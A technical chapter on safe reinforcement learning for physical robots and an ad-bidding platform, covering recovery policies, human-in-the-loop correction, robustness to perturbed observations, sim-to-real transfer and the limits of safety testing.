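On a physical robot, every sample takes real time and violating a safety constraint can break something. *Physical AI* therefore considers on-policy learning suited to simulation, where samples are easy to collect, and off-policy learning often preferable for robots. A Lagrange multiplier makes dangerous actions less attractive over many updates but cannot stop a particular action, so some researchers who train on hardware add a mechanism that blocks individual actions.

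### A second policy for emergencies

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot two policies. The task policy is trained only to earn reward, while the recovery policy is trained only to get the robot out of danger. Before each step, the task policy proposes an action and a safety critic predicts how likely that action is to lead to a violation. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

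A violation ends the episode, so the critic predicts a discounted probability and not a total cost. Its training target is

c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (predicted risk of the next state and action),

where c is 1 if the robot is already in violation and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ_risk sets how far ahead the critic looks. On the physical robot, γ_risk was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen at the next step then has a risk of 0.55, one five steps away has a risk of 0.0503, and one six steps away has a risk of 0.028. If the critic is accurate, the recovery policy takes over five steps before a certain collision.

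Both policies and the critic keep learning from stored experience during training. When the recovery policy takes over, an ordinary record would pair the recovery action with its result, and the task policy would never learn what followed from its own proposal. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action in place of the executed one in the task policy's records. If the task policy proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the record pairs driving at the wall with moving backwards. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

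The task policy learns from the relabelled records that proposing dangerous actions wastes time, but not that those actions cause collisions. If a designer removed the recovery policy after training, the deployed task policy might therefore still drive at walls.

### Trials in simulation and on a surgical robot

The safety critic has to detect danger before the task policy starts exploring, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained it and the recovery policy on examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with objects, they guided a gripper towards a block and added noise to make the gripper knock something over.

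They tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In three, the agent steered a point through obstacles or a maze, and in a fourth it navigated a maze that it saw only through images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, in one case while avoiding a moving arm. The comparison methods included a Lagrangian version of SAC that used the same safety critic and pre-training data.

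On most tasks, the earlier methods succeeded about as often as Recovery RL but violated the constraint far more. Recovery RL's recovery policy was either a network trained to choose low-risk actions or a planner that looked several steps ahead using a learned model of the environment. The choice mattered when tasks involved objects. In the block-lifting tasks, only the planning version clearly beat the earlier methods, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest this is because planning compensates better for errors in the safety critic.

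The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are delicate, expensive and somewhat imprecise. The robot had to use overhead camera images to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran three methods three times each. Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations than the Lagrangian method or SAC without a constraint, which never made progress from the harder of the two starting positions. Recovery RL also did better on a second task, in which the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone.

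### The ratio of successes to violations

Thananjeyan and colleagues summarise these results in one number,

(successes so far + 1) ÷ (violations so far + 1).

By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. Like total cost, the ratio counts every violation during online training, but it also takes successes into account. A robot that has never moved scores 1, while a robot with 30 successes and 40 violations scores 31/41, or about 0.76. A researcher who chose settings by this ratio alone could prefer the idle robot, so the separate counts of successes and violations matter too.

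The ratio leaves out violations in the pre-training data. For the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation, though several of these steps may belong to the same collision. In a hypothetical example, Recovery RL and a Lagrangian method each have 60 successes during online training, but Recovery RL has 5 violations and the Lagrangian method has 20. Their ratios are 10.2 and 2.9, so Recovery RL appears three and a half times better. Adding the 649 earlier steps to each violation count changes the ratios to 0.093 and 0.091.

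The comparison with a method that needed no such data could reverse. With 60 successes and 40 violations, unconstrained SAC would score 1.49, worse than 10.2 but much better than 0.093.

There are good reasons to treat violations in the pre-training examples differently from violations during exploration. People can supervise the collection of examples and choose how the robot approaches an obstacle, whereas violations during exploration are uncontrolled. The examples don't have to come from the task at hand, so one collection could serve many later training runs. Only a few violations may be needed. In the simulated block-lifting task, 363 of 20,000 pre-training steps contained violations, but Recovery RL still did well with only 1,000 steps, which would include about 18 violations at the same proportion. Even so, a hospital or factory that has to create the examples on its own robot must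 accept the violations in them, and the published ratio does not include those.

Recovery RL did much worse on the block-lifting task without pre-training. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pre-training hurt performance much less, so they learned most of what they needed about danger from the examples rather than from exploration.

### Danger predicted and danger missed

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when violations happened. If it was, the critic had predicted the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent it. The table leaves out two simple navigation tasks in which violations almost never occurred.

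| Task | Pre-training steps | Of these, with a violation | Violations with recovery active: network | Violations with recovery active: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not run |

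In the mazes and the basic block-lifting task, the recovery policy was usually already active. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same warning could alert a human supervisor when a good recovery policy is hard to learn. But some of those warnings probably came too late. A collision counts as a failure of recovery even if the critic's warning came only one step earlier, when the collision was already unavoidable.

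On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations. The critic had rated each of those actions as safe enough, so neither a better recovery policy nor a human who stepped in only when the critic flagged an action would have helped. This error resembles how SAC-Lagrangian underestimates cost, although Recovery RL already trains two safety critics and uses the higher prediction.

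### Treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous

A critic can miss a danger if its training data contain nothing like the current situation. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore switches to the recovery policy either when the predicted risk is high or when the critic has too little evidence for its prediction.

Their critic outputs four numbers for each state and action. One gives the predicted risk, and the other three give its uncertainty,

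uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1)),

where ν reflects how much evidence supports the prediction, and α and β describe how noisy the training targets are. With β = 1 and α = 3, a ν of 1 gives an uncertainty of 0.5, and a ν of 10 gives 0.05. On the physical robot the threshold was 0.45, so the recovery policy would take over in the first case even if the predicted risk were low.

Shithil and Liu trained a Franka arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a motherboard. They gave each method three training sessions of three hours and tested each finished policy on 50 attempts. All the methods learned off-policy. The baseline was SERL, which has no mechanism for overriding actions.

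| Method | Success after training | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL | 71% | 56 |
| SAC | 61% | 49 |
| SAC with a cost penalty | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery policy, ordinary safety critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, switching on risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, switching on risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

SERL had an unsafe event about every three minutes and SEVI about every twelve. With the same recovery policy, the new critic alone made little difference, but using its uncertainty as well halved the number of unsafe events. This would be expected if most of the remaining danger lay in situations the critic did not recognise. The robot also learned the task better, so the extra caution did not prevent useful exploration.

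Shithil and Liu present SEVI's single critic as a faster alternative to an ensemble, the approach that CAL uses. The single critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble 8.2, but the robot acted only every 100 milliseconds, so either would have been fast enough. Accuracy is the better argument for the single critic, which passed 86 per cent of safe attempts, compared with 75 per cent for the ensemble. Both flagged 82 per cent of unsafe attempts.

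As in Recovery RL, the count of unsafe events starts when online training starts. Before that, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on examples of failure, used 200 demonstrations of a human operator backing away from near-failures, and set the thresholds with another 50 failed attempts. SEVI had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than SERL, which is less than the 50 failures used for the thresholds alone. Over three sessions it had 123 fewer, so the preparation becomes more worthwhile as more sessions reuse it.

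SEVI has no guarantee against violations, and three sessions per method is a small sample. *SafeExplorer* (2026), another recent paper on recovery, reports fewer falls while training a simulated four-legged robot but leaves physical tests to future work.

### People as the safety mechanism

Another way to train a physical robot is to have a person watch it practise and take over when it needs help. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL. For most tasks, training starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. An operator can then take control with a three-dimensional mouse whenever the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from.

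The method relies on off-policy learning because the operator's actions don't come from the robot's policy. The system keeps one buffer for demonstrations and another for the robot's own practice, and it stores the operator's corrections in both. Each update draws half its records from each buffer, so a few minutes of correction can influence training long afterwards.

The table gives the training time for some of the tasks. It includes resets, pauses and computation.

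| Task | Hours of training |
|---|---|
| Inserting a solid-state drive | 1 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB connector | 2.5 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 |

Each of these policies succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, but the result is remarkable for so little training.

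The corrections were essential for the harder tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks Luo and colleagues used for this comparison. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it learned to flip an object in a pan every time, but it inserted a memory card in only 48 per cent of attempts and never assembled a car dashboard. Luo and colleagues also warn against long corrections that repeatedly finish the task for the robot, because they make the critic overestimate how much reward the policy will earn, which can destabilise training.

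Their main results include success rates, completion times and the share of steps under human control, but no count of unsafe events. The share of steps under human control fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks they plotted. It cannot replace a safety count, because steps spent preventing a collision count the same as steps spent nudging a stuck robot. It also measures duration, so a half-second intervention that prevents damage to the motherboard barely changes it.

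There is some indirect evidence that training did little damage. After the robot had assembled the parts of a motherboard, the computer started, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that training had not damaged the motherboard's delicate components. For contact tasks, a low-level controller limited what the policy could command, so the robot could safely try random actions. In the Jenga task, however, the policy commanded forces directly, and nobody corrected it during training because human feedback would have been impractical.

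Later work on human correction has kept similar measures. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests its method on five tasks with a physical arm and measures success without help, human intervention and speed of execution. Shithil and Liu's count of unsafe events is a useful exception and shows what other studies may leave unrecorded. They counted 56 unsafe events in three hours when they ran SERL, the system from which HIL-SERL developed, without human corrections. According to *Physical AI*, safe exploration on robots still requires human oversight and physical safeguards.

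### One bidding policy for a week

No operator can watch millions of auctions and take over when a bid looks wrong. Wu and colleagues tested CAL, their method for correcting underestimated costs, on an advertising platform that bids for its advertisers. Each advertiser sets a daily spending cap and a target return, the sales revenue it wants for each unit of money spent. The policy's reward is the total amount the advertisers pay, and its constraint is that each advertiser must reach its target return.

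For each advertising slot, the system predicts how much revenue the advertisement will bring in, and the bid is

weight × predicted revenue ÷ target return,

where the policy chooses a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose an advertisement has a 2 per cent chance of a click, a click has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a sale, and a sale is worth $40. The predicted revenue is 0.02 × 0.05 × $40 = 4 cents. With a target return of 4, a weight of 1 gives a bid of 1 cent, which exactly meets the target if the predictions are correct. A weight of 1.5 wins more auctions, but the return on each falls to about 2.7.

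Unlike a limit on collisions, this constraint can reasonably allow later gains to offset earlier losses. The advertiser starts the day with no revenue, so it is below its target until enough sales come in, and strong sales in the afternoon can make up for weak sales in the morning.

The experiment covered 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The platform collected 51.2 million bidding records each week, 204.8 million in total, and the algorithms could update their policies only between weeks. The bids were almost certainly placed in live auctions. Wu and colleagues describe each week as an online deployment, and their appendix says that every advertiser switched among the different algorithms' policies to even out differences between advertisers. A replay of old auctions would not need this switching, because each policy could bid for every advertiser on the same records.

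The policy that collects data in this way is also the one in use, so advertisers bear the cost of its training. If it bids too high, it keeps spending their money for a week, however quickly the mistake shows up in the records. Between deployments, the algorithm can make many updates from stored records, but it cannot try the new policy on a few auctions to check its predictions. If it underestimates the new policy's cost, the error stays hidden until the next week's bidding, whereas a trial on a robot might expose such an error within minutes.

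The table gives the results for the last two weeks. A violation is a missed target. Wu and colleagues rescaled the payments to protect commercial data.

| Method | Week 3: payments | Week 3: violation rate | Week 4: payments | Week 4: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
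| CUP (on-policy) | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments and the fewest violations in both weeks. Because the payments were rescaled, we can't tell how much more the advertisers paid under CAL. The zero for WCSAC is probably the bottom of the scale, not a week without any payments, so CAL's 226 against CUP's 96 does not mean that payments were more than twice as high. In week 4, CAL's violation rate was 2.24 percentage points, or about a ninth, lower than CUP's.

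CUP, an on-policy method, did better than every off-policy method except CAL on both measures. Off-policy methods are most useful when samples are scarce. Here each week brought 51.2 million records, but there were few chances to deploy a new policy and observe the results. Another week of data hardly changed the violation rates of WCSAC and SAC with a PID multiplier, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding on simulated tasks that extra updates did not improve the baselines' compliance.

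Even CAL missed the target in more than one case in six. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, since the bids depend on uncertain predictions of clicks and sales. The comparison covers only the five learning algorithms, so it does not show whether a bidding system that did not learn would have missed advertisers' targets more or less often.

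## Trained policies under changed conditions

The bidding policies faced the same kind of auctions in deployment as in training. A policy that moves from a simulator to a robot encounters different friction, sensors and delays, none of which appear in its training record. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a study from the University of Toronto, measures three kinds of safety separately: whether a policy satisfies its constraints, how well it withstands disturbances, and how well it transfers to a new setting.

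### Slightly wrong readings

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave slightly wrong observations to policies that had met their cost limit. The policies controlled simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run task, the robot earns reward for covering ground quickly but must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In Circle, it is rewarded for travelling round a circle but must stay inside a narrower region. Each kind of violation costs 1 per step, the cost limit is 5, and episodes last 100 to 300 steps. The main learner was on-policy PPO-Lagrangian with PID terms. The researchers trained five policies per task and tested each for 50 episodes.

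In the altered tests, each number in the robot's reading could be wrong by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The robot's true position and speed and the physics of the simulator stayed the same. Random errors imitated a noisy sensor. An attack on cost instead searched for the most harmful false reading s̃ near the true state s:

choose s̃ to maximise the average of Q_c(s, a), with a drawn from π(·|s̃).

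The policy chooses its action from the false reading, and the cost critic scores that action in the true state. An attack on reward uses the reward critic, Q_r, instead. The table gives the average cost per episode.

| Task | Correct readings | Random errors | Attack on cost | Attack on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
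| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

The average cost was within the limit on all six tasks when the readings were correct. Random errors alone pushed it over the limit on four tasks, and both attacks pushed it over on all six.

An attack that pushes a robot towards higher reward can also push it into violations, because any policy that earns more than the best permitted policy must break the limit. On four of the tasks, the robot's reward rose under this attack, so an operator who monitored only reward would have seen an improvement.

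Liu, Guo and colleagues explain the weakness with a theorem. If breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit. Suppose a cautious behaviour costs 2 per episode, a riskier and more rewarding one costs 12, and the limit is 5. A policy that takes the risky option in 30 per cent of episodes has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 and earns more than one that is always cautious. (The theorem assumes that policies can switch between behaviours in this way.)

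The theorem doesn't explain Car-Run, where the average cost was far below the cost limit but still rose to 184 in an episode of 200 steps. The cost counts steps over a speed limit, so it is zero whether the car is slow or just under the speed limit. Because this car earned reward for speed, it had probably learned to drive just under the speed limit, where a small error can put it over.

The paper also proves an upper bound on cost under attack, but the bound is too loose to give useful assurance. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the highest possible discounted cost is 200. If a false reading can change the policy's action probabilities by 0.05 in total variation distance, the bound exceeds 160,000.

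Training on false readings made policies safer but reduced their reward. Policies trained under the attack on cost stayed within the limit on all six tasks when they faced the same attack again. They earned 10 per cent less reward than the ordinary policies on Car-Run and 56 per cent less on Drone-Circle. Under the attack on reward, they exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, by up to 8.5. In theory, a policy that is safe against the most harmful reading is safe against every error of the same size or smaller, but the attack only approximates that reading because it relies on an imperfect critic.

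### On-policy and off-policy learners under attack

The same experiment included another on-policy method, FOCOPS, and two off-policy methods, SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, on the two car tasks. SAC-Lagrangian has a setting that controls how randomly it acts, and the table shows results for one of the four values the researchers tried.

| Method | Data | Car-Run: correct readings | Attack on cost | Attack on reward | Car-Circle: correct readings | Attack on cost | Attack on reward |
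|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | on-policy | 0.2 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| FOCOPS | on-policy | 0.0 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | off-policy | 0.2 | 73.3 | 21.7 | 0.9 | 92.5 | 35.0 |
| CVPO | off-policy | 0.0 | 23.2 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 51.5 |

Neither family was consistently more robust. On Car-Run, the two on-policy methods differed from each other by a factor of seven. On Car-Circle, the attack on cost hurt the off-policy methods more, but the attack on reward hurt PPO-Lagrangian most. Under the attack on cost, SAC-Lagrangian's cost on Car-Run ranged from 42 to 168 depending on its randomness setting, and the most random setting gave the worst result. Exploring with noisy actions during training apparently does not prepare a policy for noisy observations.

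The comparison also does not separate a policy's robustness from the strength of the attack on it, because each attack uses critics trained for the policy it attacks. SAC-Lagrangian already has such critics, but PPO-Lagrangian does not need them, so the researchers trained them for the attack. A method with inaccurate critics may look robust only because the attack on it is weak.

### Changed physics

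*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a simulator with two simplified quadrotor drones and a cart that balances a pole. Researchers can randomise the robot's masses and lengths, add noise or sudden jolts to its readings and commands, or apply outside forces such as wind. Constraints apply at every step, not to a total over the episode.

In one experiment on the cart, researchers measured the share of time that controllers violated a constraint as training data increased. Plain PPO reduced its violations but did not match two controllers that used a model of the cart's physics. Those two needed far less data, even though their model had wrong parameters. PPO with a safety layer, a pre-trained network that adjusts unsafe actions, ended with about as few violations as the two model-based controllers but needed much more data.

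A separate experiment tested how well controllers balanced a pole when its length changed or noise was added to the commands. PPO trained on many pole lengths balanced poles of a new length better than ordinary PPO did. RAP, which trains against simulated opponents that disturb the commands, performed well with noisy commands but less well with a changed pole. Training on false readings had carried over better to a different attack. On all six tasks, policies trained under the attack on cost also had lower costs than ordinary policies under the attack on reward. The pole experiment did not measure constraint violations before and after the change, and it did not include SAC.

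Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compared PPO with SAC in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained both on a cart and pole without disturbances, then ran 25 test episodes at each level of disturbance to the commands, the readings or the pole itself. With a constant extra force on the cart, PPO performed almost ideally up to 5 newtons. SAC did slightly better with small forces but failed quickly as they grew. PPO also performed best when the extra force followed a sawtooth pattern, while SAC did notably worse. With random noise, the algorithms differed little.

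These results slightly favour the on-policy algorithm, but they come from one simple system, and the score measured closeness to a target position. Neither algorithm had to stay within a cost limit. Training with noise had helped in the tests with false readings, but here policies trained without noise almost always did better, even in noisy tests.

### From a simulator to a robot

Engineers who train in simulation usually prepare for differences like these with domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many versions of the simulator that vary in properties such as friction and mass. The policy must then keep its average cost over all versions within the limit. If its costs on three versions of a floor are 2, 4 and 18, the average of 8 meets a limit of 10, but the policy would exceed that limit on a real floor that resembles the third version.

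*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested domain randomisation on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with five real trials for the car and ten for the Go1. The policies, trained with off-policy SAC, met the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. A Go1 policy trained with on-policy PPO also met the limit only in simulation, even though PPO trained for 200 million simulated steps and SAC for 5 million.

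The remedy that As and colleagues propose is to raise the cost wherever the simulator is least certain. After each action, the algorithm asks several versions of the simulator for the next state and adds a penalty,

training cost = cost + λ_p × (variance of the predicted next states),

where the designer chooses the weight λ_p. The policy learns to avoid situations in which small changes to the physics would matter a lot. With this penalty, the policies stayed within the limit on both robots, and PPO did so on the Go1 as well.

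The method is provably safe if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch, but checking that condition requires data from the real robot. The versions can also agree and all be wrong, for example if none of them models a loose wheel. In a simulated racing test, the method kept to the limit even though the training simulator left out some of the relevant physics, so its penalty can cover some errors of this kind.

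Another policy transferred well on average. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled Jackal robot ran 500 real trials with a policy whose training had limited the cost of the worst outcomes. Its success rate fell from 98.3 per cent in simulation to 90.0 per cent, but its safety rate hardly changed (99.1 and 99.2 per cent), so the extra failures evidently did not come from dangerous driving. However, the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials tested the policy against sensor noise and delays more than against unfamiliar surroundings.

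### Testing a policy before it acts

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test for a policy that was trained in simulation and has never acted in the real environment. The method, Dejavu, takes episodes from an older policy that already operates there safely and reweights the recorded costs according to how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions.

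Suppose the old policy turns left 50 per cent of the time and the new one would turn left 80 per cent of the time. Costs after a left turn are then multiplied by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and costs after a right turn by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If a left turn leads to a cost of 10 and a right turn to none, the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 8, which is the new policy's expected cost.

Over a long episode, these weights multiply. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a product of about 13,800, so one episode could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the product and trains the new policy to stay close to the old one. If the cap takes effect, the estimated cost can be too low, which makes the new policy look safer than it is.

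Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound from the weighted costs and deploys the new policy only if the bound is within the limit. The bound holds at every number of episodes, so Dejavu can check it repeatedly and stop the test as soon as the data suffice. With an ordinary bound, which holds only for a number of episodes fixed in advance, repeated checks would give an unsafe policy many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu also gives each later test part of a fixed allowance for error. In the experiments, the probability that any deployed policy would ever exceed the limit was at most 10 per cent if the method's assumptions held.

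A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it makes passing harder. When the weighted costs vary widely, the number of episodes needed grows roughly with

(standard deviation of the weighted cost ÷ margin below the limit)².

Testing whether a policy stays within the cost limit takes about four times as many episodes when the margin between its expected cost and the limit is halved. The best solution to the constrained problem often has a cost exactly at the limit, which leaves no margin. A policy that can pass the test in reasonable time therefore has to give up some reward.

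Tangri and Calliess ran 20 training runs on each of three tasks, using a second simulator as a stand-in for the real environment. CPO, which learned directly in that environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit. An older testing method stayed safe but hardly improved its policy. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, even after the researchers tuned SPiDR's penalty for each environment. However, SPiDR needed no data from the stand-in environment, while Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps there. Dejavu's main stated limitation is its sample efficiency, and the method also assumes that the real environment stays the same over time.

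### Averages and rare events

Dejavu's guarantee and most of the results above concern expected cost, which does not distinguish a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode from one with no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth. Both average 25, which meets the usual Safety Gym limit, but the second is less acceptable if a cost of 250 means that the robot has pinned someone against a wall.

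A short test can miss the problem. If one episode in ten is bad, ten test episodes have a 35 per cent chance of including no bad episodes and showing an average cost of zero. A limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes would reject this policy, since that average is 250. But estimating it reliably takes many more episodes, because only a tenth of the test data is used.

Rarer events need much longer tests. If a violation happens in a share p of episodes, the probability of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 2,000, this probability is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0015, so 2,000 episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of about 1,500 violations in a million episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without a violation. The COX-Q experiments tested each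 driving policy on 2,000 trips, which is enough to compare common collisions but not to rule out rare ones.

The calculation also assumes that the test episodes resemble the conditions in which the policy will be used later. The car in the Run task had an average cost of 0.2 over 250 episodes with correct readings. More of these episodes, however many, would not have shown what happened when the readings were wrong by 0.05.

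### What a training record can show

A Safety Gym run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 episodes, but hundreds of different policies produced them. If an on-policy method collects 30 episodes per batch, only the last batch or so comes from a policy close to the final one. Thirty episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation in nearly one episode in ten. An off-policy buffer may hold a thousand episodes, but they come from many earlier policies.

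The training record is much better evidence about training itself. The total cost counts harm that has already happened, so it needs no confidence interval if the cost signal is correct. The cost-per-episode curve shows whether learning was stable. If cost was still fluctuating in the last updates, further training on the robot could make a safe policy unsafe again.

The latest costs also show how close the policy is to the limit. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 24 can rise by only 4 per cent before reaching the limit, while an average of 5 can rise fivefold. But a policy can have a low cost and still have a very small physical margin, as the Run car shows. Recording the car's speed or its distance to the nearest obstacle would reveal that margin, which a cost of 0 or 1 does not.

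### Harms missing from the cost function

These tests measure only the harms that the designer wrote into the cost function. If that function covers only collisions, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side, a car could incur no cost on any trip while forcing other drivers to brake hard, so more test trips would not reveal the problem. Changed conditions can also introduce harms that the cost function did not need to cover before. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually fix constraints in advance, and proposes generating new ones from predictions of how the agent's situation will change.

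Ray and colleagues responded to this criticism mainly by arguing that algorithms can learn cost functions from human judgements. They added that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do gives a learning algorithm useful structure. The algorithm has fewer possibilities to search, so it should need fewer samples to learn what people consider unsafe.

This deals well with the difficulty of writing rules, but not with harms that nobody anticipates. People can label hard braking as unsafe only if they see it in the examples or think of it. Ray and colleagues also conjectured that constraints might make agents meet safety requirements more robustly. The failures under false readings give little support to that idea, since every policy in those tests had trained with a constraint. A fair test would run the same attacks on policies trained with a fixed penalty.
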